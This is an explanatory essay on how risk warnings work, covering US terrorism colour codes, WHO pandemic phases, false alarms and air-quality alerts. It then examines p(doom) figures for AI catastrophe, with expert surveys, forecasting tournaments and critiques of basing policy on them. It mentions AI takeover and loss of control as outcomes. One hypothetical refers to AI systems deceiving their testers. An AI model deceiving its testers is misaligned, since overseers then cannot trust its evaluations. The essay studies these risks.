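The guards are worth hiring only if the alert is both trusted and narrow, though with other figures either condition alone might be enough. A nationwide alert covers so many possible targets that even a company that fully trusts the government could reasonably do nothing.

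People also tend to lose trust in terrorism alerts. Each alert that passes without an attack or an arrest makes them expect more false alerts, even if the alert caused the terrorists to give up. Shapiro and Cohen call this a paradox, because using the system successfully undermines it. Hurricane forecasters have an easier task, because people can see that the danger was real when a storm passes by.

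Sharing the evidence can expose informants and lead terrorists to switch to places without a warning, where people may have relaxed. In the master's thesis *Improbable Success*, Cox (2010), an Arizona emergency manager (not the Tony Cox who studied risk matrices), concluded that the problem has no solution. Effective warnings need specific details, but investigators need the same details to stop the attack. He recommended educating the public in advance instead.

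Shapiro and Cohen thought it was better to rely on trust, but by 2004 many people distrusted the alerts. In a survey that August, 38% of likely voters believed officials might be using them for political reasons. In another poll of the public that month, 40% saw at least some political motive. The suspicion had some basis. A study Shapiro and Cohen cite found that President Bush's approval rating rose by about three points on average after terrorism warnings, and Ridge said in 2005 that some officials had been "really aggressive" about raising the level when he saw little reason for it.

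Local officials responded less strongly over the same period. Phoenix put its police on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert and did nothing so drastic for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but stayed at yellow afterwards, citing the lack of specific information. Compliance fell in these cases, but we can't tell whether distrust was the cause. Cost, vague instructions and learning what an orange alert involved could also explain the decline. Shapiro and Cohen had no comparison group, and much of their evidence came from interviews with officials.

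Their remedy would address several of these causes. Federal officials, states and industries would agree in advance on specific measures, such as doubling the guards at a chemical plant, and on how strong the evidence must be to request each one. More disruptive measures would require stronger evidence, so a company asked to double its guards could infer how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. France already had a system in which each alert level triggered fixed measures, including replacing garbage bins with plastic bags. But the French prime minister had the authority to order those measures, which a US president lacked.

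### One scale for two audiences

In 2009 a task force of former officials, police chiefs, governors, mayors and business leaders reviewed the color-coded alerts for the Department of Homeland Security. Its co-chair Fran Townsend reported the task force's finding that the system worked "reasonably well" for institutions such as police and fire departments but was poor at giving the public useful and credible information (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009).

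The first half of this verdict is hard to reconcile with Shapiro and Cohen, who wrote that police almost completely ignored the colors by late 2004. The task force relied on its members' experience and on expert witnesses, including two former secretaries of homeland security, who had reason to judge the system generously. Communication may also have improved after 2004. Townsend said the system had required "constant effort" between the department and first responders. If so, people who could call a federal official for details may have depended little on the color, while the public had almost no other information.

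The task force split evenly on whether to keep colors or any other graded scale, but agreed unanimously that a graded scale would need major changes. It wanted three levels instead of five, alerts for particular regions or industries, advice on what to do, and an explanation to the public after each alert. It also wanted to require officials to justify keeping the level high. Harold Schaitberger, a member of the council that received the report, said big cities seemed to have been at a "permanent orange" since 2001.

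The department abolished the colors in April 2011. Under the new National Terrorism Advisory System, it would issue an alert only for a specific or credible threat and label the threat "elevated" or "imminent". Each alert would also include a summary of the threat, steps people could take and an end date, according to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011). This design fixed the problems of inadequate instructions and an alert level that stayed at yellow. In 2015 the department added bulletins about general trends, which brought back some of the vagueness.

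It also created a new problem. A standing level is either right or wrong on any given day, but when there is no alert, people can't tell whether there is no threat or nobody is issuing alerts. The department's last bulletin, on the risk of Iranian retaliation, expired in September 2025, and it issued no new one when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. A notice on the system's website said that nobody had updated the site since February 17 because of a lapse in funding, according to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion piece by a security consultant. More than two weeks into the war there was still no alert, although 77% of voters in a poll thought a terrorist attack in response was likely (The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026)).

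### Pandemic phases that measured spread

When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) had a scale with published criteria, but the criteria concerned only where the virus was spreading. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, the highest, meant such outbreaks in another region as well. A virus could therefore reach Phase 6 even if it caused only cold symptoms.

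WHO declared phase 6 on June 11, 2009, while describing the pandemic as moderate. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect with that declaration, so the link between level and action was unusually strong. But the level didn't measure severity, which governments most needed to know to decide how much vaccine to buy. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range roughly 150,000 to 575,000). This is similar to the toll of ordinary seasonal influenza, though many more of the dead were young. Several European countries were left with large amounts of unused vaccine.

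Critics accused WHO of removing severity from its guidelines just before the pandemic, perhaps to benefit drug companies. WHO denied this, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011) reports that an independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, cleared WHO of malfeasance in its preliminary report.

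The committee's final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), upheld that conclusion but criticized the phases. It found that WHO had lacked a consistent and understandable measure of severity, which matters for policy and personal decisions even if pandemics are defined only by spread. It also found that WHO had caused confusion with a web page that said pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths, which was not part of the official definition, and that the scale had more phases than there were different responses. The committee recommended simpler phases and a separate assessment of severity for every influenza epidemic.

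It also criticized WHO for keeping secret the names of the experts who advised on the declaration. WHO had meant to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy fed suspicions about their ties to industry. In Shapiro and Cohen's terms, WHO had published its rule for setting the phase but not enough about its procedure to earn trust. In 2013 WHO cut the six phases to four and advised countries to base their responses on their own risk assessments.

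### What false alarms do

Warnings that come to nothing may reduce the response to later ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz found support for this in laboratory experiments, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned people that they would receive an electric shock, canceled the shock, and then warned them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. But the experiments didn't test whether people would be less likely to act on a later warning, because participants could do nothing to protect themselves.

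About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can study the effects of false alarms outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzed US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After accounting for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent false-alarm rate. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The study had no data on whether individuals took shelter, so the link to behavior is an inference, and an unmeasured difference between areas could explain part of the result.

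In a survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. But their beliefs about how often alarms were false did not match the actual rates. If false alarms made people ignore warnings, the effect evidently did not depend on people knowing how common false alarms were.

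Other researchers found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act. In 1996, two hurricanes prompted evacuation orders in South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that the first false alarm had little influence on South Carolina residents' decisions about the second storm.

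The different measures explain some of this disagreement. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while the other researchers relied on what people said they had done or would do, and people may overstate how readily they take shelter. One unnecessary evacuation is also much less likely than years of false alarms to teach people to ignore warnings. And people don't always consider a warning false when the storm misses them. Residents of South Carolina could see that the hurricanes were real and had turned away, but someone who hears a siren and sees no storm has no such explanation.

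*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that the relation between false alarms and decision quality is also nonlinear. In its experiment, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

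This result is encouraging for warnings about extreme risks, because officials can't avoid false alarms about them. When protection is cheap enough to be worth buying at a probability of 1%, 99 out of 100 alerts at that threshold will be false. An agency that raised its threshold until most alerts came true would leave people exposed to many threats worth guarding against. Stating the probability tells people in advance that most alerts will come to nothing, so a false alarm gives them less reason to feel misled. However, the participants played for small stakes and saw the outcome after every decision.

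### Air-quality alerts

The best evidence that an alert can change behavior comes from air pollution. Like the terrorism scale, the US Air Quality Index uses colored levels, but each of its six levels corresponds to a published range of measured pollution and comes with advice for particular groups. At orange, for example, people with asthma should cut back on long or heavy exertion outdoors, while most others can carry on as usual.

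Pollution alerts also let researchers separate the effect of an alert from the effect of the danger itself. Authorities issue them when a forecast crosses a fixed threshold, so researchers can compare days just above the threshold with days just below it, when the air is almost as bad but there is no alert. In *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health* (2009), Matthew Neidell used this method to study smog alerts in Southern California, where the threshold was a forecast of 0.20 parts per million of ozone. The alerts significantly reduced attendance at major outdoor attractions. In *Alerts Work!* (2017), Saberian, Heyes and Rivers estimated that air-quality alerts in Sydney reduced cycling by 14% to 35%.

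In *Effect of Air Quality Alerts on Human Health*, Chen and colleagues (2018) estimated that alerts in Toronto reduced emergency visits for asthma by about 25%, with a plausible range of 1% to 47%. They found no clear reduction in deaths or in most of the other illnesses they examined. This pattern makes sense because asthma is the condition for which staying indoors for a day is most likely to help quickly, but the benefit is modest and uncertain.

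People respond less when alerts are repeated, even if the alerts are accurate. *Days of Haze* (Zivin and Neidell, 2009) found that when authorities issued smog alerts on two days in a row, most of the response had disappeared by the second day. The air was still bad, so false alarms can't explain the drop. A family can easily postpone a zoo visit once, but staying indoors gets harder with each further day. Keeping up a response also got harder for police departments as they paid overtime through weeks of orange alert.

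Pollution alerts have some advantages that nobody could build into a scale for terrorism or global catastrophe. Smog is common, instruments measure it directly, and people can usually protect themselves just by changing their plans. Other features are design choices. Officials can publish the threshold for each level, limit an alert to the people at risk, set an end date, and have no more levels than there are different actions to take. The terrorism colors had none of these features at first, and officials later added only narrower targeting. The August 2004 alert, for financial firms in three places, was the most specific of the eight. The Department of Homeland Security said that this alert led to permanent protective measures at the threatened buildings. The department was describing its own work, but it made no similar claim for any of the five nationwide alerts.

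## What a p(doom) figure measures

Many people state their estimate of the risk that AI will destroy humanity as a p(doom). No instrument measures that risk, so officials can't check the figure against readings as they can an air-quality alert.

The term "p(doom)" borrows from P(*x*), the notation for the probability of *x*. It seems to have first appeared in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. For more than a decade it was shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among the site's readers and AI researchers. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

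### What the number leaves open

A p(doom) sounds like the answer to a single question, but people who give one can have different questions in mind. They may differ on at least five points:

- Which outcome counts? In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, saw about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. A list of expert estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives him a single figure, 46%.
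- By when? Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Many other figures come without a date.
- Does the figure assume that someone builds very advanced AI? Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, but only if someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
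- Which policies does it assume? Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% risk within three years, provided that governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.
- Does it report the person's own reasoning, or a view adjusted for what other people think? Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% after considering other people's opinions.

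### One set of beliefs, eight honest answers

Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050. If that happens, she sees a 20% chance that people lose control of it, and if they do, a 50% chance that humanity goes extinct. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that any disaster would follow quickly and that no weaker AI could cause one. Her p(doom) then depends on the question:

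| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2050? | 60% × 20% × 50% | 6% |
| Will it do so if someone builds superintelligence? | 20% × 50% | 10% |
| Will people lose control of AI by 2050? | 60% × 20% | 12% |
| Will they do so if someone builds superintelligence? | 20% | 20% |

Her p(doom) also depends on which policies and dates the question assumes. Her 60% chance of superintelligence by 2050 might combine a 25% chance that governments sign a treaty preventing it until after 2050 with an 80% chance of superintelligence if they don't (75% × 80% = 60%). Without a treaty, her figures are 8% for extinction and 16% for losing control. If she also gives superintelligence a 90% chance by 2100, her figures for the century are 9% and 18%.

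All eight answers follow from the same beliefs, so two people who agree about everything could report 6% and 20% and think they disagree. People with different beliefs could also report the same number. Someone else might be certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2050 but see only a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 10% chance that losing control would lead to extinction. He and she could both report a p(doom) of 10%, though his probability of extinction by 2050 is 1% and hers is 6%.

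### How one writer went from 3.38% to 17.42%

The difference between a person's own model and their adjusted view can be even larger. In 2025 a blogger published a p(doom) of 3.38%, based on 11 claims listed by the debate host Liron Shapira, such as that human-level AI is far off and that AI will not be a physical threat. Shapira argues that anyone who does not expect doom must accept at least one of the claims. The blogger therefore estimated the probability that each claim was false and multiplied the results, which gave 37.5% before adjustment.

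That seemed far too high, so the blogger reduced it for three reasons. People have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates. And the AI developers and government officials who knew most about the technology did not seem alarmed. The blogger turned each reason into a "Bayes factor", a number for how strongly a piece of evidence should shift the odds. Together they cut the figure elevenfold, to 3.38%.

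A year later the blogger's own model gave 42.22%. The blogger now rejected the first and third reasons, partly because developers had begun to warn of the danger themselves, but still gave superforecasters a weight of 60%. Their median estimate for 2050 was 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Most of the 14-percentage-point increase in the blogger's published figure came from the change of method, as the blogger acknowledged. The estimate from the blogger's own model rose by less than 5 points, and applying the new method to the old 37.5% would have given about 15.5%.

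The blogger also called the 60% weight largely arbitrary and noted that one could average on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 4.9%. Switching between two reasonable averaging methods therefore changes the result by a factor of more than three, even though the blogger's figure has two decimal places. In addition, the superforecasters' 0.88% was the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, which is a different event from the one in the blogger's model.

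Multiplying 11 probabilities also makes the starting figure sensitive to small changes in each one. A result of 42% corresponds to an average of about 92.5% per step, while an average of 85% would give 17%.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Surveys can remove some of this ambiguity by asking everyone the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked about extinction caused by AI by 2100. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large US government tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute experimented with bonuses for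 people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

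The intervals show only how far each median might have moved with a different sample of similar people. Individual estimates varied far more, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect people's general outlook on danger rather than their knowledge of AI.

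The participants volunteered, so they don't represent their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The organizers also showed participants earlier estimates of AI risk, which may have influenced their answers.

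The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a much larger and broader sample. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted people who had recently published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. They asked 1,321 respondents how likely it was that progress in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. The question set no date. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

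Whether the result is 5% or 16% depends on what one wants to know. If eight people say 2% and two say 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 17.6%. The median describes a typical respondent's answer. The mean is a better guide to action if any of the ten could be right and nobody can tell which, because a one in five chance that the risk is 80% is serious. But a few careless high answers can also raise the mean a lot.

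Because 85% of the researchers did not respond, the answers could be unrepresentative. Grace and colleagues limited what people could learn about the subject before agreeing to take part, paid participants, and found no sign of a large bias. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners did not dominate the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may be biased in another way, by attracting researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

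Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. This could mean that the arguments for danger are good, or that people who are already worried think about the risks more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise linked some of the disagreement among AI experts to their familiarity with basic AI safety ideas. That link has the same two possible explanations. Grace's team ran the researcher survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

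### What newer panels ask

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel that began with 339 experts in 2025 and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions settle most of the ambiguities in a p(doom). In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It asked this separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

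| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same group's typical answer varies by a factor of 125 depending on the date and the pace of progress. The questions did not specify future policy, which also affected the answers. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others did not.

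The severity threshold makes an equally large difference. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median forecast was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. These answers and the ones about a tenth of humanity are rough points on one exceedance curve, and someone could call either "the chance of an AI disaster".

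*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a definition between these two. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants revise their answers after seeing those of the group. In late 2025 its 272 experts judged that, on current policies, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. These estimates are far higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, but the panel's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed the national security field using a threshold of 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents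 saw at least a 5% chance of that.

A p(doom) figure also depends on who is asked. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who allowed publication. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the 2023 researchers' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their average answer was 50.5% before the discussion began. People in both groups already cared enough about the subject to attend.

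| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% (middle 90%) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% (middle half) |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or disempowerment | 40% to 60% | 50.5% | – |

Even the summit's attendees interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still largely shaped the future after humans were gone. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing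 about 3 percentage points.

### Why nobody can score these figures

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Conditions that make a forecast clearer often make it even harder to test. At most one of the panel's two scenarios will happen, so the forecasts for the other can't be tested. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, so it can't be tested if governments regulate, which such forecasts might lead them to do.

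Researchers can still check the forecasters in indirect ways. The most direct of these is to see how they did on questions with earlier answers. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the groups. Both had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the progress that occurred:

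| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same general progress in AI, so the evidence is much weaker than that. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by less than 4 to 1.

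Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

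The institute also compared accuracy on these questions with beliefs about existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. A person's record on the short-run questions therefore gives little reason to prefer a high p(doom) or a low one.

The superforecasters' errors about AI progress still give some reason to raise their risk estimates, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, a researcher who became certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2050 would raise her probability of extinction from 6% to 10%. In the tournament, the experts' median risk estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap must come from different views about what advanced AI would do, unless the superforecasters had thought such AI very unlikely this century.

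Later answers support this interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on its panel raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Assuming AI will outperform most professionals at non-physical work this century, their median date for this is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. But in mid-2026, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was still only 2.4%.

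### Do the answers fit together?

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever the future holds. For example, extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey followed this rule as a group. Of those asked a question with no time limit, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. In a different random group, asked about the next 100 years, 41% did.

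They did less well on another rule. A third group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the estimates should have been lower, but 51% of the group gave at least 10%, compared with 47% for the broader question. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the estimates were lower. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

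A larger inconsistency appears in a question that every respondent received. They had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%. Without that assumption, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%. Assuming such powerful AI should have raised the risk, if it changed it at all. Seeing the good outcomes on the same page probably lowered people's estimates of the worst one. Grace and colleagues described the answers as "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but not for these means.

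The same survey found that wording affected forecasts of when AI would reach that level. People asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Wording can have a far larger effect on the general public, as the extinction surveys with percentages and "1 in X" odds showed. If a group's answers fail such consistency tests, at least some of them are wrong. Answers that pass can still be wrong, since one person's consistent beliefs can give 1% and another's 50%.

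### Does debate bring people closer?

If two camps disagreed only because each knew things the other didn't, exchanging arguments should bring their estimates closer. In the tournament, few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, in which busy, mostly anonymous people exchanged written comments and might wait a week for a reply.

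The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive exchange with 22 people, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. They also looked for developments in the next few years that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity by causing a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly such harm might come.

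The groups' estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of about 167, so at least one group must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more. The tournament could not show which one. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, so the finding supports the lower figures, but only weakly, because understanding other participants is different from understanding AI.

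Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that their p(doom) figure is right, unless they reached it independently. Kauk asked 241 language models a question that researchers had answered in 2023. The models' answers had a median of 10% and varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. The models had probably learned from many of the same texts, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Human forecasters could also come to agree because they have all read the same few surveys.

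The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The results will help test views of AI progress but may do little to settle who is right about extinction, because the participants most worried about AI and those least worried made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run questions.

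## What p(doom) figures do to debate and policy

People already use p(doom) figures to argue about AI, though nobody is likely to find out soon which figure is right. Some of the sharpest critics of this practice believe the danger is real. They object that a listener learns too little from a p(doom) about why someone is worried or what that person thinks people should do.

### The same figure for different reasons

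Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 90%. The first used to say 99% and became more hopeful after studying a promising safety technique. The second used to say 50% and became more worried after watching AI systems deceive their testers. The first researcher's evidence shifted their odds by a factor of 11 toward safety, and the second's shifted theirs by a factor of 9 toward catastrophe. Each could learn a lot from the other's evidence, but if they exchanged only their current figures, they would learn only that they agree.

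A p(doom) doesn't show which claims about AI someone accepts, and those are claims people can argue about with evidence. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, about 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. On a five-point scale of agreement with the second statement, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. The beliefs in the survey tended to go together, so a single figure may still be a guide to the whole set. It would be a very rough one, since Field counted correlations as low as 0.25 as links between beliefs, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

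Liron Shapira, the debate host, asks his guests for a p(doom) anyway. He concedes that if everyone's figure lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether it was 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and some give figures like 0.1%. He thinks a guest's p(doom) provides about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, and that it is the first thing to ask for. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated AI policy with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Shapira thinks that gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

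People's words and mood can hide how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who says "I'm worried about AI" could put the chance at 2% or at 80%, and some safety researchers are cheerful even though they expect a catastrophe. Lina Khan described herself as an optimist, and listeners would have taken that at face value if she had not also given a figure of 15%.

People's policy views may not follow from their figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that a high p(doom) has become a way for people in the AI safety community to signal commitment to the cause. If people choose figures to match their side, their figures will agree with their policy views without being the reason for them. People with low figures can also want strong action. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, quoted in *Bentham’s Bulldog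 is wrong about AI risk*, put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, which is optimistic by the standards of people who study the subject, but still wanted the world to do much more to prevent it.

### Forecasts and choices

The risk from AI depends on what companies and governments decide to do. For this reason, Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, calls the idea of a probability of doom "badly misleading" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He became frustrated with the term when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change the outcome. He thinks it is useful mainly as marketing, because a forceful figure from a respected person makes others stop and think.

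Some arithmetic shows what the figure leaves out. Suppose an analyst sees a 30% risk if companies race ahead and a 5% risk if governments make them slow down, and gives the slowdown a 40% chance. Her p(doom) is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

Two colleagues might both put the overall risk at 20% but disagree about whether a slowdown would help. One thinks the risk would be 25 percentage points lower if governments were persuaded to act than if they weren't, while the other thinks it would be the same.

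If she later becomes 80% confident that governments will act, her figure falls to 10%. A lawmaker who hears that it has halved might conclude that action has become less urgent. But she lowered it only because she expects governments to act, and her estimate of what a slowdown would achieve has not changed.

Defenders reply that a forecast can include the forecaster's own behavior. Someone whose best efforts would change the risk by 0.01 percentage points has practically the same p(doom) whatever they do. This reply works for most people, but not for a president or the head of an AI company, whose decisions are part of what everyone else is trying to forecast.

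Astronomers avoid the problem by calculating an asteroid's impact probability as if nobody will deflect it. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that AI forecasters could do the same. If people did nothing, there would be no advanced AI and no risk. Forecasters could instead imagine companies making AI more capable without making it safer, but companies also work on control and reliability because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster can still compare two specific policies, as the analyst does, without defining a world where nobody tries to reduce the risk.

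Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for about two decades, would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent it than for their p(doom). His question addresses what policy to adopt, which a p(doom) leaves out, but it assumes that a policy either prevents extinction or doesn't. Most policies would only make extinction less likely, so people still need probabilities to compare them.

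### Guesses as a basis for law

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, object mainly that basing policy on p(doom) figures is illegitimate. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a bare probability is not a reason. Forecasters could justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or their own record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI resembles nothing that has happened before, that no theory of it compares with the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, and that a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show skill at forecasting something so different.

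Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They compare two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

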